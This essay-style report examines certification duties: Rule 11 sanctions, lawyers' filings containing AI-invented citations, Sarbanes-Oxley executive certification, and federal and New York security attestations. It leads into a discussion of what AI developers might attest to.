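Congress restored mandatory sanctions for one kind of case. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 covers private suits under the federal securities laws, typically by investors who say a company misled them. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Avoiding Rule 11 Sanctions By Withdrawing Complaint* explains that, at the end of a case, the judge must record specific findings on whether each party and each lawyer complied with Rule 11 in any complaint, any response to a complaint and any motion that could decide the case. If the judge finds a violation, a sanction is mandatory, as Cote (2010), a federal trial judge in New York, explained in *In re Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Limited Securities Litigation*.

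This system is stronger on paper than the 1983 rule because the judge must examine everyone's conduct even if nobody complains, but judges have often ignored that requirement. Weinstein (2012), in *Ignoring the Mandatory*, reports that courts decided numerous securities fraud cases in 2010 and 2011, but only a handful of decisions mentioned the required findings. Sanctions under the provision were very likely uncommon in those years.

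Henderson and Hubbard (2014), in *Do Judges Follow the Law?*, used the provision to test whether judges obey a clear command from Congress. They chose it because its wording is unambiguous, so differences of interpretation could not excuse a judge's failure to make the findings. They found noncompliance, and said so in the title of the published version, *Judicial noncompliance with mandatory procedural rules under the private securities litigation reform act* (2015).

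One likely reason is that the parties have little to gain by reminding the judge. The winning side would have its own papers examined too, and parties who have settled usually want the case to be over. Judges were also reluctant to impose sanctions when the 1983 rule made them mandatory.

An appeals court can require the findings if someone asks. FBT Gibbons' *Securities Plaintiffs Beware* reports that in *Scott v. Vantage Corp.*, a federal appeals court held that suing to force a settlement may violate Rule 11 and can lead to mandatory sanctions under the Act. The judge must assess each party and lawyer by what they knew when the suit began.

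The Act also made securities complaints harder to write and suspended discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending. Those changes, rather than the mandatory sanctions, could therefore explain any fall in weak securities suits, particularly since judges seldom made the findings required to impose the sanctions.

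## Why do lawyers still file citations invented by AI?

Lawyers still file invented citations mainly because they trust the AI tool or assume a colleague has checked its output, and bigger fines do little to change either belief. Nobody knows whether sanctions have made other lawyers more careful, because nobody counts the filings prepared with AI.

A legal argument usually rests on earlier court decisions, which the lawyer cites by name and volume. AI chatbots sometimes produce citations to decisions that don't exist, known as hallucinations. These fake citations should be about the easiest problem for a certification duty to address. Rule 11 already covers them, a search of a free website can expose one within minutes, and no one can defend a nonexistent decision as a reasonable reading of the law. Judges in the 1980s rarely saw such clear violations.

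### Mata v. Avianca

The first such case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, which came before Judge Castel in 2023. A passenger said a serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read none of the decisions it cited. He testified that he had looked it over for "flow" and large grammatical errors.

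Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. Neither of the plaintiff's lawyers withdrew the filing. When Castel ordered them to produce copies, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. One supposed decision began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until late May, almost three months after the first filing.

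Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to every judge the fake opinions named as an author. The $5,000 was a little above the median sanction in the District of Columbia in the late 1980s, but well below it after adjusting for inflation.

Castel had raised the matter himself, so the lawyers had no safe harbor. But under appeals court decisions that bind federal judges in New York, a judge who acts without a motion must find subjective bad faith, while an opponent's motion requires only unreasonable conduct. A merely careless lawyer there can often avoid sanctions either way, by withdrawing the paper if an opponent complains or pleading an honest mistake if the judge does. Castel narrowed this gap by treating the absence of any inquiry as evidence of bad faith. He added that the record would have looked quite different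 if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after the airline's reply.

### How many cases have followed?

The usual source for counts of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. In December 2025 it had 712 cases and was growing by five or six a day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By late November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Langham (2026) gives the American cases by year: 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July.

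Most of the offenders are not lawyers. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) breaks down the 1,345 cases on the list in April 2026. People without a lawyer accounted for 803, lawyers for 509 and judges for 16.

Lawyers who file invented citations mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Pfefferkorn did not compare the firm-size figures with the share of all lawsuits that small firms handle, so they do not prove that small firms are more careless.

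The growth may have stopped. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI tools.

Some of the decline could come from delay in finding cases. The list had 719 cases when Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) appeared in January, but the November total includes about 940 from before 2026. Charlotin presumably found many of these later. If he finds another 86 cases from the third quarter, its total will match the first quarter's. The fourth quarter was on course for only about 200 cases, which is harder to explain by delay.

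The database is also a poor sample of what lawyers file. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that lawyers quietly withdrew after an opponent complained. It covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to search. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

### Why some judges gave up on modest fines

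In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco of the federal trial court in northern Alabama decided *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which lawyers from a large firm had filed two motions with five invented citations. She wrote that "reprimands and modest fines" were not enough for such conduct, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Most of the fines she listed from earlier cases were between $500 and $5,000. If fines and embarrassment worked, she reasoned, there would not be so many cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case, reported them to the state bar and made them send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases.

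Judge Manasco could not use Rule 11 because the papers were discovery motions, which the 1993 amendment had exempted. She relied instead on the court's inherent authority and found conduct equivalent to bad faith. The firm pointed out that genuine decisions supported the same legal points, but she called that pure luck and refused to reduce the penalty.

Some judges have seen a lawyer file invented citations again after a milder response. *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (Cole, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York imposed case-ending sanctions because a lawyer had failed to "learn from his mistakes". Such a penalty decides the lawsuit against the client, who may have known nothing about the citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed such a sanction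 and then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

Violations can be brazen. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a brief appealing a Rule 11 sanction contained invented quotations about Rule 11 itself, two of them attributed to *Cooter & Gell*. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that ignorance of the risks of using AI was no longer an excuse, and the court fined the lawyer $2,500.

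Other penalties have been much larger. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeals court that ordered lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus more than $30,000 of their opponents' legal fees and double their opponents' court costs. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that Oregon's Court of Appeals has adopted a fee schedule that charges for each infraction.

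But most cases still end without a fine. By Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025, or 19%, and in 58 of the 668 from 2026, or 9%. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties, and judges are often lenient with people who have no lawyer, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found in New York's state courts. ComplexDiscovery puts total penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000. If that covers roughly the same cases as Charlotin's 462 for the quarter, the average was about $310 per case.

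Judges are still inconsistent in how they treat lawyers. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of erroneous and invented citations and wanted a sanction. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, question whether harsh penalties are justified when the harm to the case is usually minimal, and want judges to distinguish reckless conduct from honest mistakes.

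### Do rising counts show that deterrence failed?

Lawyers' use of AI has grown, which weakens Manasco's argument from the number of cases. The argument is common; Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, also observes that *Mata* was supposed to deter other lawyers but that invented citations then rose alarmingly. The number of cases depends on how many filings involve AI, how often the tool invents a citation, how often the signer fails to check and how often a court notices. Sanctions on signers are meant to change only how often signers fail to check.

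The numbers in this table are invented to show how the count can mislead.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| Share in which the tool invents a citation | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Share of those that the signer fails to check | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Share of the resulting bad filings that courts notice | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Cases in the database | 100 | 400 | 240 |

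In the second year, signers become much more careful, yet the number of cases quadruples. In the third year, they become slightly less careful, but the number falls by 40% because the tool has improved. Similarly, if Charlotin is right about what caused the real decline in 2026, we can learn little about deterrence from it.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the best earlier models. Newer models also put more citations in each document. The test does not cover models from late 2026, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of the surge in federal civil suits by people without lawyers, found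 that complaints with signs of AI use contained more citations than others but fared worse in court.

Science has a better measure of invented citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Because the audit did not depend on complaints, it can track the rate over time.

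No comparable audit of court filings seems to exist, nor does any study of how sanctions affect later filings. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that courts do not report these sanctions centrally, and leaves open whether larger penalties or special AI orders deter lawyers. A researcher could check random filings for invented citations before and after a court imposed a heavy sanction or a new certificate, and compare them with filings from similar courts that did neither.

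The closest evidence so far on how often lawyers file invented citations comes from *Johnson v. Dunn*. The accused lawyers' firm hired outside lawyers, who checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases in which the accused lawyers or their close colleagues had appeared. They found no other invented citations. This suggests that invented citations were rare in this group, but it doesn't show how common they are among other lawyers.

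### A second certificate for AI

Some judges responded to invented citations by requiring another certification. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of their filings or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed reports or a traditional legal database. The Fifth Circuit then proposed a similar rule for its own cases that also covered people without lawyers.

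The court received 13 comments. Elrod recalls that many called the rule unnecessary because Rule 11 and its counterpart for appeals already required accuracy. The court concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct, so it dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher* it conceded that the problem had since grown and showed "no sign of abating". It is unclear whether the certificate would have helped, since the number of cases rose both in courts that had one and in courts that did not, and nobody has compared the two.

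Such requirements have spread elsewhere. Judges across the country have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from duties to disclose its use to outright bans, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*. Newer rules tend to address the citations rather than the use of AI. One state amended its court rules in 2026 so that filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Texas has proposed that signers vouch that their citations, quotations and accounts of decisions are not fabricated, and California's state bar has proposed a duty to verify that cited authorities exist, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

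Critics rightly say that a separate certificate duplicates Rule 11, because a lawyer who cites a fake decision without checking has already broken that rule. They also fear that it will discourage legitimate use of AI, since lawyers may avoid a helpful tool if declaring it puts the brief under suspicion. It is also hard to say where AI drafting begins. The tools in Pfefferkorn's cases include Grammarly, a writing aid that many people would not think to declare. Artigliere (2025), in *When AI Policies Fail*, thought that severe sanctions could also discourage responsible use of AI. Rules about citations largely avoid this objection, since they apply equally to briefs written without AI.

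Supporters reply that a specific certificate reminds people to check. Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers may not grasp that AI tools can be wrong until every court makes every lawyer declare that they understand this. Even then, she expects some would sign and file invented citations anyway. LoDuca's conduct supports her doubts, because he swore to the truth of a filing whose sources he had never opened.

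A specific certificate could also make it easier for judges acting on their own initiative to find bad faith. An ordinary signature implies a reasonable inquiry without describing one, but a lawyer who signs a statement that a person checked every citation, when nobody did, has said something false about a simple fact.

### Why signers don't check

Lawyers who knew how often AI invents citations would usually check them. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a three-in-four chance of containing at least one fake, if errors were independent. Suppose someone catches one in five briefs that contain a fake, and the fine is $3,000. Filing without checking then costs about $440 on average, while spending an hour looking up the citations costs the lawyer $150. Even a modest fine therefore meets the earlier test of when checking pays. But a lawyer who believes the risk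 is zero would not check, whatever the fine.

Schwartz, for example, testified that he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", and when he couldn't find one of the cases, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. Requiring a signature cannot correct this kind of ignorance unless the form warns that AI can invent cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people without lawyers often don't know this either, and that they lack access to commercial legal databases.

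Lawyers' ignorance of the risk explains less of the problem each year. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a lawyer who had published a warning about unverified AI and had already been sanctioned by another court for at least 12 invalid citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) recounts *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When opponents pointed out fabricated quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

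These lawyers knew the general risk but apparently trusted the output in front of them. Some of that trust comes from the brand. Pfefferkorn could identify the tool in 34 cases, 6 of which involved tools from Westlaw, a leading legal research company. UNC Law Library cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialized legal products. Requiring a signature can address misplaced trust, because signers know there is something to check and a penalty gives them a reason to check it.

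That reason weakens as the tools improve. If a tool invented only one citation in a thousand, the expected penalty for not checking the same 20 citations would fall from about $440 to $12. The remaining errors are also harder to find. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Elrod and Calvert (2026) describe a shift from fake cases to false quotations from real cases and false claims about them. To catch those, the signer has to read the decision, which takes far longer than confirming that it exists.

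Some lawyers also lack the time or tools to check citations. Schwartz's firm had a limited research subscription with poor access to federal decisions, and solo lawyers often have nobody to share the work. The threat of sanctions can make checking a higher priority, but it does not give overworked lawyers more time. Courts could help by running citations through checking software when they receive a filing, which would also reduce the burden on opposing parties, who now find many of the fakes.

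When several lawyers handle a document, the names on it have often made each feel safe relying on another, though this is when naming the person responsible should help most. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a supervising lawyer added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's drafts. The colleague signed and filed them without checking the citations, and the head of the group, whose name was also in the signature block, assumed that others had checked. Judge Manasco punished all three. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Kansas judge sanctioned several lawyers who had signed briefs with fabricated authority.

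Rule 11 lets a signer reasonably rely on someone else's checking, but none of the three lawyers in Alabama had asked whether anyone had checked. In its first response to the judge, their firm promised to have someone confirm before filing that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. At the hearing, it added that it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify any paper they sign, even when a senior colleague sends it to them.

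## What happened when company executives had to certify?

Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports. Companies responded by collecting signatures from many of their staff, but there is little evidence that signing alone made the reports more accurate. Regulators have seldom punished a false certification except as part of a fraud case.

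Executives' duty to certify comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after huge accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron, the telephone company WorldCom and others. This duty is a closer precedent than Rule 11 for attestation by companies, because no opposing lawyer checks a company's accounts for mistakes and outsiders cannot see the underlying records. Some people now propose a version for AI developers.

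### Two certificates, two standards of fault

Under section 302 of the Act, both officers must sign a certificate in fixed wording with every quarterly and annual report. The Securities and Exchange Commission implemented the section through its rule *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). The officers certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no important false or misleading statement and fairly presents the company's finances.

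The phrase about knowledge resembles the 1938 version of Rule 11, which required only an honest belief, so an executive who knew nothing could truthfully sign that part. But the officers also certify that they have set up procedures to bring important information to their attention, and have evaluated those procedures within the 90 days before filing. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the company's financial controls. An executive who stayed ignorant by never evaluating the procedures has therefore signed a false statement. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by law professor Marc Steinberg and a coauthor, argues that section 302 covers negligence as well as intentional wrongdoing.

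Section 906 requires a second certificate and makes a false one a crime. Under the text in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer also acts "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. Both offenses require knowledge, so an executive who signs false accounts out of carelessness commits neither offense.

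### Chains of sub-certification

The head of a large company cannot personally check thousands of accounts, so most companies ask employees to sign sub-certifications, internal statements that the information they supplied is right. The practice spread quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) describes a survey of 555 corporate finance officials, taken about a year after the Act. More than two-thirds, including officials at private companies, had to certify information they provided.

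According to the Society for Corporate Governance (2018), an association of governance professionals, the signers by then commonly included division presidents, controllers, internal auditors, and treasury and tax staff. Some certified the whole report and others only their own area. EY's *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance* describes a more recent survey of 102 public companies. Nearly all collected sub-certifications every quarter, often from large groups of employees, and many were automating the process.

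A chain like this puts the question to the people most likely to know the answer, which was one of Justice O'Connor's reasons for holding the client responsible in *Business Guides*. But it also lets the top executive cite the certifications from below when the accounts turn out to be wrong. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020) wrote that chief executives and finance chiefs were "seeking refuge" in sub-certifications, which had become more detailed every year, and asked what good they were.

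The surveys measure how common sub-certifications are, not how many errors they catch. Most companies in the EY survey relied on a standard core of questions, and an employee who answers the same questions every quarter may stop thinking about them. The chain could also discourage people from reporting fraud, because an employee who knows that a manager has falsely certified figures may conclude that responsibility now lies with the manager.

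### Did investors value the first signatures?

The cleanest test of the effect of signing came from an SEC order issued shortly before the Act. On June 27, 2002, the SEC ordered the top officers of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent financial reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. About 690 of the companies had to respond by August 14. If investors had doubted the accounts and trusted the oaths, share prices should have risen when the officers signed.

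To test this, researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and treat the rest of a day's movement as a possible response to the news. For example, if a company's shares usually move by the same percentage as the market, but rise by 1.4% on the day its officers certify while the market rises by 0.5%, the "abnormal return" is 0.9%. An average over many companies can reveal an effect that one company's return can't prove.

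Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* and called certification a "non-event". Stock prices did not react significantly when companies certified or when others missed the deadline. Haslem explained that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Florida State University, 2007). All the companies that failed to certify were in bankruptcy or had well-publicized accounting problems, so investors learned little from their failure to certify.

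Griffin (2003), in research with David Lont, disputed the earlier study's design. Many late companies certified eventually, so they made a poor comparison group. The earlier study also did not account for the dates of companies' earnings announcements, which move prices too. Griffin and Lont found that prices moved more, in either direction, around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act and the first certificates. Griffin thought investors were unsure what certification would cost, especially at smaller companies. The larger price movements therefore show that investors paid attention, but not that they trusted the accounts more.

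*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified. The most detailed evidence of a benefit is in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003). Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 40 banking companies covered by the order. Their shares did not react when the order was announced. But when the first two banks certified on July 31, shares in the others also rose, perhaps because investors now expected all of them to certify. Hirtle therefore added each bank's return on July 31 to its return on the day it certified.

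| Banks | Abnormal return on certification day | Including July 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All banks under the order | 0.2% to 0.3%, not significant | 0.85% to 1.0% |
| Certified by August 9 | 0.8% to 1.0% | 1.4% to 2.0% |
| Certified August 12–13 | Not significant | 0.3% to 0.7%, marginal at best |
| Certified on August 14 | Not significant | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| Next 25 largest banks, outside the order | Not significant | Not significant |

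For a bank worth $10 billion, a gain of 0.85% to 1% is $85 million to $100 million. Hirtle argues that the banks gained because outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans and trading positions, which makes an insider's oath worth more. Banks with more of these assets tended to gain more, and analysts' forecasts of the certifying banks' earnings moved closer together over the following year.

The clearest one-day result comes from only about ten banks, and the group as a whole showed a significant gain only after Hirtle added July 31. But coincidence is less likely because the 25 banks outside the order showed no similar gain, and general good news for banks should have lifted them too. Those 25 banks were much smaller on average, but the smaller banks under the order also gained.

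These studies can show only whether investors valued the oath. Most of the reports already existed when officers swore to them, so the studies could not test whether executives prepare better reports when they know they will have to sign them.

### Signing, auditing and internal controls

Signing's effect on later accounts is much harder to isolate, because the Act also imposed new rules on auditors, lawyers, directors and financial analysts. Section 404 made management report each year on the company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a requirement that a second person approve a payment. The SEC issued the rule for these reports, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), about ten months after certification began.

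In principle, researchers could use this gap to separate the effect of signing from that of the later reports. But executives and auditors had other reasons to be careful in those months, because Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed. The section 302 certificate also covered controls from the start, so an improvement in that period could have come from better procedures rather than the signature.

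*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified by choice were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. However, honest executives have less to fear from signing, so they are more likely to volunteer. The result suggests that a voluntary certificate helps investors identify careful companies, but not that making the others sign would change their behavior.

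*Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) examined the Act as a whole and found that overconfident chief executives invested less and took fewer risks afterwards. Their companies also performed better, which suggests that many of the abandoned projects were bad ones. A fall in investment alone could have been a sign of chilling, with executives giving up good projects out of fear. The study attributes the improvement to closer oversight and exposure to other viewpoints, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from signing.

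### What did certification cost?

The SEC expected certification to take little time. It estimated that "reading and thinking critically" about a foreign company's annual report before signing would take five hours. Its estimates for all the affected forms add up to about 250,000 extra hours a year of companies' own time.

The estimate assumed that companies already had procedures for gathering the information, so it left out most of what they later built. Asking 200 employees to spend an hour each quarter on a sub-certification alone takes 800 hours a year. Better information may justify the work, but the amount of work clearly depends more on how many people must sign beforehand than on the person who signs the final certificate.

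A company can escape the certification duty by giving up its public listing. This also frees it from the Act's other requirements for public companies, so one could not tell from the number of companies that delisted how many did so to keep their executives from having to sign.

### Few penalties for false certificates

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025), the full study behind the blog article, covers more than two decades of SEC enforcement. From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing chief executives or finance chiefs of violating the certification rule, compared with 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. Those accused were usually officers of small companies, and actions against officers of S&P 500 companies were "nearly nonexistent".

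Nearly all of these actions also included a fraud claim against the officer. Steinberg and Steinberg found what appears to be the only one that rested solely on a knowingly false certificate, and none that rested solely on a negligent one. The SEC has settled many cases over negligent certification, but it adds a fraud claim when a case goes to court.

If about 5,000 companies file reports, at a rough guess, fewer than one in a thousand faced such an action in a typical year. By the earlier test of when checking is worthwhile, a risk that small gives an executive little reason to check unless the penalty is enormous. The low number could also mean that executives rarely sign false reports, but Steinberg and Steinberg reject this explanation. They call the SEC's restraint a deliberate policy choice and note that the agency also avoids pursuing senior executives of large companies for neglect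 in other ways.

A certificate can simplify what a regulator has to prove. In 2014, the SEC accused the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI of falsely certifying that they had evaluated the company's internal controls (Mondaq, 2014). To prove this, the SEC had to establish whether the evaluation took place, but not whether either man knew of false figures in the accounts.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

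Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. The case involved a $2.7 billion overstatement of earnings and was widely considered one of the strongest against any executive, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty, PBS reported, and five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

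Lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* did not think the certification law itself had failed. Jurors had to complete a 37-page verdict form on which, one lawyer said, the charges "all kind of blended together". Another pointed out that if jurors had believed Scrushy knew of the fraud, they would also have concluded that the certificate was false.

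Lawmakers wanted executives to answer personally for their companies' accounts, but section 906 does not make fraud much easier to prove, because prosecutors must still show that the signer knew the accounts were false. An executive who convinces the jury that subordinates hid the fraud escapes the certification charge along with the others. If prosecutors do prove the fraud, the certificate can increase the sentence.

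Scrushy later settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million, according to JURIST's *SEC settles Scrushy accounting fraud case for $81M* (2007). The SEC alleged in its complaint that the overstatements had continued through the third quarter of 2002. If so, the company was still issuing false figures after certification began.

### Does signing make people more honest?

A signature might change behavior by reminding people of their duty to be truthful, even if they expect no penalty. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, reported that people were more honest when they signed a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. The proposed explanation was that signing first brings honesty to mind before people answer. Moving a signature line is easy, and various government agencies did so.

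The five original researchers and two others tested the effect again and could not reproduce it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports no difference in five related experiments with 4,559 participants. Mazar, who co-wrote both papers, notes on a website about the research that a direct repetition of one of the original laboratory studies also failed. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

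These experiments mainly compared two places to sign, so they do not prove that a signature has no effect. Some other laboratory studies found that people cheat less after an explicit promise to be honest. But participants in those studies usually make a new promise about a small task, while executives sign the same prescribed words every quarter with their careers at stake. The case for executive certification therefore has to rest mainly on penalties and on the checking people do before they sign.

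### The secure software form

Technical attestations are closer to what AI laws require, because they describe how a company builds or protects a system. The US government introduced an attestation for software after attacks such as the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used program. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies to obtain attestations from their software suppliers. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, MeriTalk reports. Suppliers used the form to attest that they followed a set of secure development practices.

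The requirement lasted less than two years after that. On January 23, 2026, the office's director withdrew it in a memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it kept agencies from tailoring their demands to their own risks and failed to address insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, or write contracts that let them request a list of a program's components.

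The memorandum gives no figures for the form's cost or its effect on security, so "unproven" is fair but "burdensome" is open to dispute. Lipner, the head of the software industry group SAFECode, wrote that his organization had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". Its main concern had been that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's security framework. He argued that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet that framework's requirements and produce the records to show it.

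Both men could be right about different companies. A supplier that already follows the practices can sign at little cost, while one that doesn't must either change how it works or lie. A high cost for the second supplier may mean that the form is working as intended, or that the practices do not suit its product. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the new approach to increase uncertainty for suppliers, since each agency can now ask for something different.

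The form's brief use also shows how easily a government can remove a duty that rests on an executive memorandum. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to add the collection of these forms to the federal purchasing rules.

### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York State has enforced a technical certificate more actively. Its Department of Financial Services requires the firms it regulates to certify each year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules. According to the National Law Review, a firm must base the certificate on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" that it materially complied.

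The insurers First Unum and Paul Revere paid $1.8 million after two security incidents, according to the law firm Linklaters. The rules call for multi-factor authentication, where users prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. First Unum had installed it by the second incident, but a configuration error let too many computers bypass it, and the company again certified that it complied. Linklaters thought the department might have tolerated the delay and the mistake, but not what it saw as a false certificate.

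Other penalties under the same rules have been similar in size. Pillsbury reports that the dental insurance administrator Healthplex agreed in August 2025 to pay $2 million after an attacker got into an employee's email and reached the private data of tens of thousands of people. Delta Dental companies agreed to pay $2.25 million in April 2026 over a 2023 breach, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). Pillsbury notes that the settlement barred them from recovering the money from an insurer. The penalties were for poor security and late reporting as well as any false certificate, so nobody can tell how much certification added to the amounts.

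In all three New York cases, the investigation followed a security incident, so a firm with the same weaknesses but no incident might never have faced questions. Suppose a firm can pay $30,000 to test its login system before it certifies, and the test would prevent a $2 million penalty. If the yearly chance of a breach that leads to that penalty is 2%, the test saves an average of $40,000 in penalties, which is more than it costs. At 1% it saves $20,000, and the firm would need another reason to pay for it, such as avoiding the harm from the breach itself.

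### When no opponent reads the filing

In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers challenged the fake citations after two weeks. According to the SEC, HealthSouth reported false figures for more than six years, although investors and analysts could read every report. Investors cannot inspect a company's ledgers the way anyone can look up a court decision, so a false executive certificate usually comes to light only if an insider talks, a regulator investigates or something goes visibly wrong.

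Executives certify without an opponent, which also removes much of the incentive for side disputes. Shareholders could sue, but they had more to prove than an opponent seeking legal fees under the 1983 rule. Carter Ledyard & Milburn report that shareholders tried and failed to use inaccurate section 302 certificates as evidence of an intent to deceive. Executive certification therefore produced less of the litigation that had troubled the courts under Rule 11, but it also lacked a source of enforcement that had cost the government little.

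Companies responded to this weaker threat with far more extensive compliance systems than most law firms built under Rule 11. Fear of prison may explain some of that, and so may the auditors and control reports that the Act introduced. The wording of the certificates probably also mattered. Unlike Rule 11, section 302 requires signers to state that they maintain and evaluate particular procedures, and New York requires firms to keep the supporting documents. An investigator can ask for those records years later, and if they don't exist, the certificate was false regardless of what the signer believed about the company.

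## What must AI developers and deployers attest to?

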